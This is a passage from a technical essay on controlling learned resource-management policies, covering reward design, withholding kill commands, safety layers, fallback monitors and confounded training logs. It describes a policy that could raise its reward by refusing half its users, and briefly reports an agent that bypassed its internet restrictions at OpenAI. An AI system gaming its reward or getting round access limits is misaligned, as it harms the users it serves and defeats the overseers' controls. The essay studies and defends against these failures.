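With a limit on requests, the policy can directly avoid slow responses by turning requests away. To discourage this, the reward includes a term, weighted 0.12, for the share of requests that succeed. The term equals 1 if at least 99% succeed and the logarithm of the share otherwise.

That is a weak deterrent. Suppose refusing half the requests would cut average latency from 50 to 20 ms. The latency score would rise from 0.5 to 1, which at a weight of 0.50 adds 0.25 to the reward. If refused requests count as failures and the logarithm is natural, the success term would fall by

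0.12 × (1 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.20.

The policy would increase its reward by about 0.05 by turning away half its users. Under severe overload, the latency score can fall to −1. Restoring it to 1 would add one point to the reward, while refusing nine requests in ten would subtract only 0.40.

The range of the control prevents this. The policy can set the gateway's limit to one, two or three times the request rate in the recorded traffic, so it can't set a limit below the traffic it is supposed to serve. A designer who extended the range below one would need a different reward, such as one that counts each refused request as a very slow request. If the memory policy's reward measured only the jobs that survived, it would need a similar change to account for the jobs the policy kills.

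### What extra levers cost to learn

*Mitigating Temporal Blindness* shows that a policy can learn to act through another controller, but not whether it would have learned better with direct control of the replicas. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of task, uses direct control. At each step the policy adds or removes up to two replicas, within a range of one to ten, and pays 0.01 dollars for each replica it runs plus a penalty for missing its service target. The two studies differ in too many other ways for their scores to show whether direct control improves learning.

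Decima, an older system, provides a closer test. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a learned scheduler for jobs with many dependent stages. Decima repeatedly picks a stage to run next and sets a cap on the number of workers for the whole job. The cap gives it indirect control over each stage. If a job has ten workers, four of them on one stage, Decima can add two more to that stage by selecting it and raising the job's cap to twelve.

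Mao and colleagues also trained a version that set the number of workers for each stage directly. It performed no better than the version with coarser, indirect control, and it took substantially longer to train because it had more possible schedules to explore.

When Mao and colleagues removed the control altogether, Decima had no cap and gave every free worker to a single stage. It couldn't keep up with the arriving jobs even at a moderate load of 55%. None of the other components they removed mattered as much. A designer who withholds a control should therefore check that the policy can still achieve the same effect in another way.

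Decima also cannot preempt, or interrupt work in progress, which is the scheduler's nearest equivalent of a kill command. It can take workers from a job only when a stage finishes. Mao and colleagues left preemption out to keep the learning problem manageable, and they give two reasons why adding it would be hard. First, a scheduler that could interrupt any set of workers would have 2⁵⁰ choices, about a million billion, at every decision on their 50-worker test cluster. Second, preemption might require much more frequent decisions. A scheduler that decides ten times as often must divide the credit for each finished job among ten times as many actions.

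The memory policy would face the first problem only if it managed many jobs. For one job, adding a kill command raises the number of actions from two to three. For fifty jobs, letting the policy kill any combination brings back the 2⁵⁰ choices, while allowing at most one kill per interval leaves 51. The restricted command would handle most runaway jobs and be far easier to learn, but every kill the policy tried during training would still destroy a job.

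Mao and colleagues suggest that future work could give preemption to a second learned agent, which would decide what to interrupt while the first continued to assign workers. This would keep each agent's set of actions small, but every job's completion time would depend on both agents, and the designer would again have to work out which of them to credit.

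## Keeping direct control away from the policy

A policy in training has to try actions before it knows what they are worth, which researchers call exploration. Often the policy does this by choosing at random in a small fraction of its decisions. If one of the actions kills a job, some of those random choices will kill jobs for no reason.

Suppose a company trains the memory policy on 1,000 working machines. Each machine makes a decision every two minutes, or 720 a day. In 1% of decisions the policy picks at random from ten actions, one of which is a kill. The number of random kills per day is

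1,000 × 720 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 720.

Most short jobs would avoid a random kill, because each decision has only a 0.1% chance of causing one. But a job that runs for five hours would have a 14% chance of being killed this way, and one that runs all day would have a 51% chance. At VERA's training pace of one decision every two seconds, the same settings would produce about 43 random kills a day.

The losses from exploration are one safety reason to withhold the kill command. Another is that rare disasters give the policy very little to learn from. By the previous section's estimate, about 165 trials are enough to learn that killing a job with fast-climbing memory saves half a job on average. Suppose that one such job in a thousand is a service on which 2,000 other jobs depend. Killing climbing jobs then loses an extra two jobs on average, so it does more harm than good. In 165 trials, the policy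 has an 85% chance of never killing such a service, in which case it would learn that the kill command is safe. A large penalty doesn't help until the policy has incurred it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent has to break a constraint repeatedly before a penalty teaches it to stop.

Errors in the reward make direct control riskier, because a policy exploits them through whatever actions it has. The autoscaling reward in the previous section would have favoured turning away half the users, but the gateway setting's range didn't allow it. Designers can limit the damage from errors they don't foresee by restricting the policy's actions.

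A reviewer can also check a small fixed controller far more thoroughly than a neural network. A rule that rejects any limit below the job's recent peak plus a margin is one line of code, and its effect on any input is easy to work out. VERA's policy network is tiny by current standards, with two layers of 32 units, but even its simplest version has about 1,600 adjustable numbers, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing by reading them. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why operating-system engineers distrust such networks. It is hard to write every bad state of a machine into a training objective, and a software update can outdate the training data. Engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure, and a hostile program could manipulate the network into harming other programs.

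Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but the proofs often require a model of the surrounding system. Saxena and colleagues note that such models are hard to build for an operating system and only approximate its behaviour. One could prove, for example, that a policy never cuts a limit by more than a tenth at a time, but whether such a cut is safe depends on what the job does next.

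Finally, some actions are irreversible. If a limit is too tight, the policy can raise it while the job is still alive, but it can't undo killing the job.

### What offline training and simulation change

Of the reasons to withhold direct control, the risk of exploration is the one that offline training weakens most. Random kills in a simulator do no real damage, and Pramono and colleagues trained VERA on 3,353 recorded runs. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) describes early exploration in the real environment, which offline training avoids, as an especially risky stage for data-centre cooling.

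The 720 kills are not a decisive objection, even on live machines. If killing a climbing job saves half a job on average, killing 1,440 of them a day, about three for every two machines, would offset the 720 lost. The designer could also exclude the kill command from random exploration and try it only on climbing jobs, which would take a few hundred trials instead of 720 kills every day.

Simulation helps less with rare disasters, because a simulator can stage one as often as the designer likes, but only if the designer thought to include it. For example, the service with 2,000 dependants appears in the simulation only if somebody knew about the dependence. Recorded data has a similar gap. If nobody used a kill command on the recorded machines, the data contains no examples of its effects.

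Offline training doesn't correct the reward, and it gives the policy the simulator's errors to exploit as well. The network remains as hard to interpret as before, although engineers can run many more tests on it. Irreversible actions are harmless only until the policy is deployed. The argument for withholding the kill command from a policy trained offline therefore depends mainly on what the policy might do in situations its training didn't cover.

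### Advice only

In the most cautious arrangement, the policy only recommends actions and people carry them out. Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind developed such a system for data-centre cooling in 2016. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) reports that operators learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But the operators found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the system could save as much energy without their involvement.

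A policy can also start by giving advice and be given control later. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, sets out a plan to run a policy in a simulator, then on a small physical test rig, and then in "shadow mode" in a real data centre. The policy would next get limited, supervised control of non-critical equipment, and only then wider autonomy.

VERA has reached the shadow stage. In the test of 100 runs described earlier, Pramono and colleagues logged a new memory limit from the policy every five seconds without applying it. They counted a run against VERA or the standard Kubernetes recommender if the job's memory use ever exceeded that recommender's limit.

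| Workload | Runs | VERA's limit too low | Standard recommender's limit too low | Headroom VERA would have reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph analysis | 50 | 0 | 7 | 30.0% |
| In-memory data analysis | 15 | 0 | 13 | 62.7% |
| Molecular simulation | 18 | 1 | 4 | 25.5% |
| Machine learning | 17 | 0 | 6 | 15.4% |
| All | 100 | 1 | 30 | 31.6% |

The standard recommender was a weak baseline. It bases its limits on up to eight days of past use, and a job running for the first time has no usage history. It never produced a usable recommendation for the in-memory jobs. For one, it suggested 2.8 GiB when the job was already using 10.7 GiB. Even without those jobs, VERA does clearly better, with one failure in 85 runs compared with the recommender's 17.

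The table shows the most economical of four versions of VERA, which differ in how heavily the reward penalises cutting a limit while a job is starting up. As that penalty rose from 0.15 to 0.75, the headroom reclaimed fell from 31.6% to 9.6%. The two versions with the lighter penalties each had one failure in 100 runs, and the other two had none. Pramono and colleagues take this to confirm that the penalty is critical, but a difference of one run is weak evidence. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, and no failures with a rate of up to about 4%.

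Attribution is easy in this test because the recommenders only logged their limits, which had no effect on the job's memory use. Anyone can therefore work out afterwards whether the job would have outgrown a given limit. This amounts to a difference reward that needs no extra run for the comparison, since the same run serves for both recommenders. Kills from background pressure are not counted. For these reasons, 100 runs can clearly separate VERA from the standard recommender, whereas the memory example needs thousands of intervals to separate two limits.

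For the same reason, the test can't show how jobs or the policy would react to VERA's limits. A job short of memory might slow down or drop cached files instead of being killed. The rate of memory failures, which the policy uses as an early warning of a kill, would also change. In the test, the original limits were in force, so that rate couldn't respond to the policy's choices, and the test didn't show whether the policy would respond to the warning when its own limit was the cause.

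In one run, VERA's limit settled around 20 GiB, compared with the original 57 GiB, and on a working cluster a scheduler would probably fill the freed memory with other jobs. In the version of the memory example where a tight limit kills the job in only an extra 0.5% of intervals, the tight limit scores 0.005 higher than the loose one. If the new jobs raised background kills by one percentage point, the tight limit would instead score 0.005 lower, but its score on a recorded run would not change.

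Pramono and colleagues leave enforcement to future work, including the question of whether Kubernetes will honour a lower limit on a running container.

### Setpoints, bounds and corrections

A designer can put a fixed controller between the policy and the machinery. The policy may choose only a setpoint, a target for the controller to reach, as in the autoscaling study. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane used this kind of supervisory control in two commercial buildings, with a policy that learned from offline data. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

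*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, drawing on that work, that the designer can guarantee constraints on the policy's actions by construction, but can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within their constraints. Likewise, the designer of a memory policy can guarantee that it never orders a kill, but cannot guarantee that the job will survive.

In 2018 Google replaced its advisory system with one that has more direct control, within limits that the operators set. Every five minutes the new system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions it has low confidence in, checks the rest against the operators' list of constraints, and sends the best ones to the data centre. The local control system there checks them against its own constraints before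 applying them. If the AI system breaks a constraint, control automatically passes to a neutral state, and operators can return to the on-site rules at any time.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. The baseline is the data centres' past performance, so other changes over those months could have contributed. The survey also doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning. A controller that learns to predict temperatures and then searches for a good action doesn't learn from a penalty for overheating, so the question of how much of the heat to blame on the controller doesn't arise in the same form.

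VERA uses much simpler bounds. Its policy can't set a memory limit below 64 MB or above twice the original, and each step changes the limit by at most 10%. Pramono and colleagues say three steps are enough to absorb a 52% jump in memory use, but their arithmetic uses steps of 15%. Three steps of 10% raise the limit by 33%, so the bound slows the policy's response to such jumps more than they suggest.

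Limits on a policy's actions also make exploration tolerable. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller for a data centre's fans and water flow. The controller learned a simple model of the building by trying safe settings at random.

Dalal and colleagues proposed a more flexible bound in 2018, a "safety layer" that changes an unsafe action as little as possible. Let μ be the action the policy proposes, c the current reading of some quantity such as temperature, and C its ceiling. A small network, trained beforehand on recorded steps, estimates g, the change in the reading per unit of action. For a single constraint and a single control, the corrected action is

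a = μ − λ·g, where λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C) / g²).

Suppose a server room is at 26 °C and must not exceed 27, and removing one point of fan power warms it by 0.2 degrees by the next step. The policy proposes removing 8 points, which would bring the room to 27.6 degrees. Then λ = 0.6 / 0.04 = 15, and the corrected action is 8 − 15 × 0.2 = 5 points, which brings the room to 27. If the proposal had been safe, λ would have been zero and the layer would have left the action unchanged.

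In simulated physical tasks, Dalal and colleagues' safety layer prevented all constraint violations, while penalties in the reward did not. The formula relies on the assumptions that an action takes effect quickly and in proportion to its size, and that at most one constraint is close to being violated at a time. These assumptions suit fans and robot arms. A similar layer on a memory policy could keep the limit above a job's current use, but it couldn't protect a job whose demand suddenly jumps. It also couldn't make a small correction to a decision to kill a job, because the job is either killed or left running. For discrete choices like this, Dalal and colleagues suggest training a classifier on past data to rule out unsafe actions.

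Later evidence suggests that correcting unsafe actions works better than relying on penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that a cooling controller that first imitated existing behaviour and then had its unsafe actions corrected produced far fewer temperature violations than one trained with penalties, and still saved substantial power. It also notes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

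### Monitors that fall back to a default

A monitor lets the policy act freely until something looks wrong, then switches to a safe default. In *SOL*, Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues (2022) built a framework that works this way for the small management programs that run on every server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They counted 77 such programs and judged that 35% could benefit from learning on the server itself.

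SOL runs learning and acting in separate loops, so a stalled model can't stall the controls. It discards invalid readings and replaces the model's predictions with a default when their accuracy drops. If no fresh prediction arrives in time, the acting loop takes a safe action. A further check, independent of the model, monitors signs of harm, such as customers' programs waiting for a processor. Engineers can also shut down a learning program and restore the server without knowing how the program works.

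Wang and colleagues built three programs in SOL and deliberately broke them. One learns when to run processors faster than normal, another lends out idle processor cores, and the third moves rarely used memory to slower storage.

| Program | Failure or difficulty | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | Model always picks the top speed for a job limited by its disk | Power up 268% | Power up 18% |
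| Processor speed | Model stalls for 30 seconds as work ends | Power up 36% | Power up 3% |
| Processor speed | 5% of readings are invalid | Performance down 17% | No loss |
| Core lending | Misleading readings from periods when every core is busy | Slowest responses up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
| Memory placement | Workload keeps changing abruptly | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

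These effects are large, but Wang and colleagues ran the tests on a single server, and most of the failures were ones they had designed the safeguards to catch.

The processor-speed program explores in 10% of its decisions, ten times the rate in the fleet example. This is acceptable because it chooses among three speeds, and the worst random choice runs a processor at the wrong speed for one second. A monitor limits how long harm lasts, which is enough when the harm is wasted power. It can't bring back a killed job, so a kill command needs a check before it takes effect. Detection can take a long time even when the harm is reversible. In SOL's tests, when the memory-placement model became inaccurate, checking only for harm took several minutes to restore the target, whereas checking the model's accuracy prevented the failure.

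Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each safeguard to one learning program, while properties such as fairness between jobs may depend on several programs at once. They instead propose guardrails for the whole operating system, each pairing a property to watch with an action to take when the property fails. The action may be to record the problem, switch to a known safe policy, retrain the model, or lower the priority of some tasks or kill them. When the action is to kill a task, a fixed rule issues the command rather than the learned policy.

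Saxena and colleagues demonstrate a guardrail on LinnOS, a model that predicts which storage requests will be slow so that the system can redirect them to another copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often the model has wrongly sent a request to a slow disk, and it turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. Average delays fell after the guardrail triggered. This is one example from a proposal, and they acknowledge that with several guardrails, correcting one violation could cause another.

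### Penalising influence

All these methods require the designer to know which controls to withhold. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) consider a reward that penalizes the agent for gaining influence it doesn't need. For example, a cleaning robot should avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never spills any. If a policy can end a job through a side effect nobody noticed, such a penalty might discourage it from doing so, even though the designer didn't forbid it.

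One candidate measure of influence is empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action A could carry about the resulting state S:

empowerment = max I(A; S),

where I is the mutual information in bits and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If a tight limit and a loose limit always led to different states, the memory policy would have 1 bit. A kill command would raise this to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

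However, a command that killed every job on the machine would add the same 0.58 bits. Amodei and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a button that cuts power to a million homes but counts as only one bit. They also warn that an agent might break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The memory policy could similarly kill the job, because neither limit affects a dead job. Amodei and colleagues present the penalty as an idea for research, and its faults are serious enough that a designer who knows about a dangerous command should withhold it from the policy.

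### What withholding costs

The most obvious drawback is lost performance. Gamble and Gao kept Google's cooling system within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller energy savings. On the memory machine, some jobs fail that killing a job with climbing memory use would have saved. OpenAI accepted a far broader loss in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

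Withholding direct control also slows the response, since tightening a limit step by step takes longer than killing the job, and waiting for a person to approve each action may take even longer. A compromise is to let the policy request a kill and have a fixed rule approve it immediately if the job's resource use is climbing and nothing else depends on the job. This keeps most of the speed, but somebody has to maintain the list of dependencies.

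The fixed controller may also make mistakes. Saxena and colleagues point out that ordinary operating systems can take up to 500 milliseconds to allocate a large block of memory and can leave processors idle while tasks wait. They add that engineers hold learned policies to stricter standards than hand-written rules. A fair evaluation compares the policy with the controller that would replace it, including that controller's mistakes.

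This matters most when choosing the fallback limit. In the run where the standard Kubernetes recommender suggested 2.8 GiB for a job using 10.7 GiB, a monitor that overrode VERA with that suggestion would have killed the job if the new limit took effect. Falling back to the job's original limit of 57 GiB would have wasted memory but kept the job running.

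## Whether other controllers add noise or bias

The case for penalizing the policy in full assumes that background kills are equally likely under either limit. If they aren't, they bias the comparison instead of just adding noise, and more data won't remove that bias.

The assumption can fail in several ways. The policy may learn from old logs in which operators chose limits to suit conditions that nobody recorded. Another controller may react to the limits the policy sets. That controller may also be learning, so its behaviour changes during training. Or the policy and the other controller may keep adjusting to each other in a cycle.

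### Logs in which the limit followed hidden conditions

Suppose the machine is busy half the time and quiet the other half. Background pressure kills the job in 18% of busy intervals and 2% of quiet ones, so the average is still 10%. A tight limit still adds 2 percentage points to the kill rate in both. The logs come from human operators who tightened limits at busy times to free memory. They chose a tight limit in 90% of busy intervals and 10% of quiet ones, and the logs don't record which intervals were busy.

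Busy intervals made up 90% of those with a tight limit, so the logged kill rate for a tight limit is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 4% = 18.4%. For a loose limit it is 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.6%. Other operators might instead have loosened limits at busy times to protect the jobs.

| How the operators chose | Kills under a tight limit | Kills under a loose limit | Apparent effect of a tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
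| Tight in 90% of busy and 10% of quiet intervals | 18.4% | 3.6% | +14.8 points |
| Tight in 10% of busy and 90% of quiet intervals | 5.6% | 16.4% | −10.8 points |
| By tossing a coin | 12% | 10% | +2 points |

The first habit exaggerates the effect more than sevenfold, and the second reverses its sign. A policy trained on the second set of logs would choose the tight limit. One trained on the first set would correctly choose the loose limit, but only by luck, because those logs would make tight limits look much worse even if they actually added 0.5 points and were the better choice.

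A much weaker habit can also lead the policy to the wrong choice. If operators chose tight limits in 46% of busy intervals and 54% of quiet ones, the apparent effect would shrink to 0.7 points. The saved memory is worth 1 point, so the policy would choose the tight limit.

By the earlier formula, the policy also needs only about 130 intervals under each limit to detect the false 10.8-point effect, compared with about 3,800 to detect the true effect.

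Statisticians write the logged rate as P(kill | tight) and the rate that setting the limit would produce as P(kill | do(tight)). In the second set of logs, P(kill | tight) is 5.6%, while P(kill | do(tight)) is 12%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that calculating a policy's value requires the kind of probability written with "do".

A confounded decision process extends this problem to sequences of decisions. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) define it in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a process in which a condition hidden from the learner can influence the logged action, the reward and the next state at each step, all of which the learner observes.

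### Why random choices remove the error

If a policy that learns online sets the limit by a coin toss, tight intervals are busy as often as loose ones, and the comparison is 12% against 10%, without anyone having to know which intervals were busy. The coin toss satisfies the independence condition that the earlier proof requires for undeserved penalties to cancel. Kaddour and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning is already causal. Their short answer is yes, but they distinguish learners that can experiment from those that have only a fixed set of records.

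The policy doesn't have to choose each limit half the time, and its choices can depend on what it observes. For example, it might read the machine's load and tighten the limit more often when the load is high. The comparison remains fair as long as training compares actions taken at the same load. If the training program doesn't store the load reading, it can't make that comparison, and the policy's data has the same problem as the operators' logs. An override can also make the limit in force differ from the one the policy randomly chose.

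### What confounded logs can still support

A designer who has only logs can try to recover the effect, but each method needs an assumption that the logs can't fully check.

The simplest remedy is to record the hidden condition. Comparing 20% with 18% in busy intervals and 4% with 2% in quiet ones gives the right answer of 2 points. This works only if the record includes everything that influenced both the limit and the kills, and if operators used both limits in each condition. The comparison also depends heavily on rare cases, such as a loose limit at a busy time. It needs about 20,000 logged intervals in all when operators follow their habits 90% of the time, compared with about 7,600 when coin tosses set the limit.

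A rough substitute for the condition helps only a little. Suppose a load sensor is right 80% of the time about whether the machine is busy. Comparing intervals with the same reading lowers the apparent effect in the first set of logs only from 14.8 points to about 12.6. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) uses such substitutes, or proxies, in a more elaborate way to estimate a policy's value without observing the condition. Such methods need proxies that carry enough information about the condition.

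The cause labels from the section on charging a share would work better here, because kills at the job's own limit occur in 2% of tight intervals and no loose ones, whatever the operators' habit. But if jobs also need more memory at busy times, tight limits will kill more of them then, and the operators' habit will distort the labelled counts too.

#### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is unrelated to the hidden condition. Suppose the operators' control panel starts each interval with a randomly chosen default, and a tight default makes them choose a tight limit 20 percentage points more often at both busy and quiet times. Kills will then be 0.4 percentage points more common after a tight default. Dividing 0.4 by 0.20 gives the true effect, 2 percentage points.

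This method gives a much weaker signal than a direct experiment, so detecting a difference of 0.4 points takes about 96,000 intervals under each default, 25 times as many. A designer who can randomise the default can often randomise the limit as well, so the method is most useful when chance or an old administrative rule has already supplied the instrument.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. It assumes that once the current observed state is known, the past reveals nothing more about the hidden condition. A busy spell that lasts for hours violates this assumption unless the recorded state shows that the system is busy. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) makes a similar assumption and notes that it rules out hidden conditions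 that past actions influence. The assumption would therefore fail if a scheduler filled the memory freed by a tight limit with new jobs and the logs didn't record what the scheduler did.

#### Bounds

A designer can calculate the range of effects that the logs allow instead of estimating the effect. In the second set of logs, operators chose a tight limit half the time, and 5.6% of those intervals ended in a kill. Under a tight limit, anywhere from none to all of the other intervals might have ended in a kill, so the true kill rate for a tight limit is between 2.8% and 52.8%. For a loose limit, the range is 8.2% to 58.2%. The true rates of 12% and 10% are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which limit is better.

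Li and colleagues apply this reasoning at every step of a longer task. Their lower bound on the value of action x in state s is

Q(s, x) = P(x | s)·[r + γ·V(s′)] + P(not x | s)·[a + γ·min V].

For the occasions when the demonstrator, whose behaviour the logs record, chose x, the first part uses the average reward r and the expected value V(s′) of the next state. For all other occasions, the second part assumes the lowest possible reward a and the worst possible next state. The learner picks the action with the highest lower bound, which guarantees a minimum level of performance but not the right choice. In the memory example, the learner would choose the tight limit, because 52.8% is a better worst case than 58.2%.

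The designer can narrow the range by assuming that hidden conditions had only a limited influence on past choices. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the narrowest bounds on a policy's value that the data and such assumptions support. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a number Γ to limit how far hidden conditions can shift the odds of an action.

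In the second set of logs, the overall odds of a tight limit were even, but they were 1 to 9 at busy times and 9 to 1 at quiet times, so Γ was 9. With Γ = 9, the ranges are about 3% to 28% for a tight limit and 9% to 54% for a loose one. A designer who assumed Γ = 2 would get 4% to 8% for tight and 12% to 25% for loose. Neither range contains the true value, and because the two don't overlap, the designer would be confident in a wrong answer. The designer can't tell from the logs alone which Γ is correct.

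### Experiments with hidden information

Li and colleagues tested their lower bound on twelve Atari games. A skilled program played with the whole screen visible, and the learners saw records of its actions and results with part of the screen masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent's paddle. The program tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked more effective in the records than they were.

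The scores in the table are averages over the twelve games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the skilled player scores 1. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a standard method that learns to predict the return from each action.

| Learner, after 1 million steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN trained on the skilled player's games | 0.10 |
| The same with a memory network | 0.09 |
| DQN playing the masked game itself | 0.13 |
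| DQN using the lower bound | 1.04 |

The gap is large, but hidden information may not explain all of it. The lower bound gives a poor score to any action the demonstrator rarely chose, which steers the learner towards imitating the demonstrator, an expert. Ordinary DQN often overrates actions that are rare in its data, even when nothing is hidden. The operators of a real machine may also be much worse examples to imitate.

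Acting online removes the bias, but learning can still be slow. The learner that played for itself had no confounding and still scored only 0.13. Li and colleagues report that it usually began to improve after about 3 million steps.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combines the two sources of data. It uses confounded logs to calculate an upper bound φ on the value of each state, then lets the policy learn online with an extra reward of γ·φ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from state s to s′. This rewards moves towards promising states without changing which policy is best, although misleading logs can still slow learning.

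Juliani and colleagues tested their method on 18 simulated robot tasks with some sensor readings hidden. The average score was 1.29 times that of a learner without the extra reward. Using CQL, which ignores confounding, to derive the rewards from the same logs gave an average of 0.85. The median for Juliani and colleagues' method was only 1.09, so a few large gains account for much of the average improvement. A learner with a memory network had a higher average, 1.93, but a lower median, 0.89. When all four joint and torso angles of a hopping robot were hidden, the method scored 305, practically the same as the 304 without it, so the rewards derived from the logs did not make up for the missing readings.

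### When another controller reacts

Randomising the policy's choices prevents hidden conditions from influencing them, but other controllers can still respond to those choices. Suppose a scheduler responds to tight limits. It might fill the freed memory with new jobs, which raises background kills from 10% to 13%, or move neighbouring jobs away, which lowers them to 7%.

| Limit and reaction | Background kills | Reward, all kills charged | Reward, only kills at the limit charged |
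|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10% | −0.10 | 0 |
| Tight, no reaction | 10% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Tight, scheduler adds jobs | 13% | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Tight, scheduler moves jobs away | 7% | −0.08 | −0.01 |

The scheduler's reaction is part of the effect of choosing a tight limit. If it moves jobs away, a tight limit really does lead to fewer deaths, and the full charge correctly favours it. A designer who subtracts the scheduler's contribution as somebody else's doing would train the policy to choose the loose limit. The last column is the same for all three reactions, because labels miss indirect effects. (Whether the policy should be free to exploit such a reaction is a separate question.)

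If another controller reacts to the policy, even a well-randomised experiment can give the wrong sign. Suppose a policy sets the limits for all fifty jobs on a machine, and background kills fall steadily from 10% when every limit is loose to 4% when every limit is tight. With tight limits on a random half of the jobs, the background rate is 7%. The tight half loses 9% of its jobs and the loose half 7%, so tight limits seem to raise the kill rate by 2 percentage points. But switching the whole machine from loose to tight would cut kills from 10% to 6%, which is the 4% background rate plus those 2 points. Comparing the halves doesn't show this benefit because the loose half also gains from the memory that the tight half frees. Penalising the policy for every job killed on the machine would include it.

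*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect at Netflix. Netflix had capped the data rate of its videos early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and congestion had fallen. But when researchers capped a random share of the traffic on a congested network, the capped videos seemed to get slightly worse connections.

Spang and colleagues then used two similar links to the same internet provider. They capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other for five days, covering about 14 million sessions. On each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput (the rate at which data arrived) than uncapped ones. But compared with uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped link, throughput on the mostly capped link was 12% higher for capped sessions and 16% higher for the few uncapped ones. Capping had relieved congestion for capped and uncapped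 sessions alike, so the benefit didn't show up in comparisons within either link.

Before the experiment, playback stalled in 20% more sessions on one link than on the other, but the two links didn't differ significantly in throughput. The evidence for the reversed sign is therefore strong, at least for this pair of links.

### A second learner and loops that chase each other

If the other controller is also learning, the background rate can change during training. Suppose a second policy gradually learns to spread its jobs out, so that background kills fall from 18% in the first half of training to 2% in the second. Meanwhile, the memory policy goes from choosing tight limits 90% of the time to 10%. The pooled data then show a kill rate of 18.4% with tight limits and 3.6% without them. These are the same figures as in the operators' logs, but here the background rate differs between early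 and late training instead of between busy and quiet periods. Training methods that reuse old experience are vulnerable to this bias. Comparing only recent choices mostly avoids it.

Recent data doesn't show how the second learner will adapt. It may need a week of tight limits to learn to use the freed memory, while the policy's experiments last a few minutes. An unbiased estimate of the short-term effect can therefore still differ from the effect of a permanent change.

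Two controllers can also chase each other without either of them learning. Suppose the scheduler adds jobs after a tight interval, making the next one busy, and removes them after a loose interval, making the next one quiet. The memory policy loosens the limit after a busy interval and tightens it after a quiet one. Together they produce a cycle of four intervals:

| Interval | Limit | Machine | Chance of a kill |
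|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tight | Quiet | 4% |
| 2 | Tight | Busy | 20% |
| 3 | Loose | Busy | 18% |
| 4 | Loose | Quiet | 2% |

A policy that always chose the tight limit would keep the machine busy and lose the job in 20% of intervals, while one that always chose the loose limit would lose it in 2%, so the true gap is 18 points. The limit seems to have only its usual 2-point effect because the average loss rate is 12% under a tight limit and 10% under a loose one.

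Random choices would reveal this gap if the penalty for each choice also covered the following interval. A tight limit would then add 2 points to the penalty at once and 16 more in the next interval. A penalty confined to the current interval would leave out those 16 points, however much data the policy collected. Making one controller much slower than the other often prevents such cycles and gives the designer time to see how one reacts before the other adjusts again.

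### Staged experiments on live systems

When controllers react to each other, an experiment must change enough of the system to include those reactions. Spang and colleagues recommend a switchback, which applies the new method to nearly all traffic in some randomly chosen periods and the old method in the others. They simulated one by taking data from their two links on alternate days. The simulated switchback's 95% confidence intervals included every effect they had measured by comparing the links. A single switch partway through the five days gave biased results for some measures, including throughput, because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic.

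For the memory policy, a switchback could set every limit on a machine by the same rule for a day at a time. Each period must be long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade. Spang and colleagues treat sessions within a period as dependent, so a long period provides little more than one observation. A month of day-long periods on one machine would yield only about thirty observations, so a policy learning from such data would need many machines.

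Putting a whole machine under an untested policy is risky, so the designer might start with a small share of the machine's jobs and increase that share gradually. This also tests for reactions. If kills among the jobs outside the experiment change as the share grows, the two groups are affecting each other.

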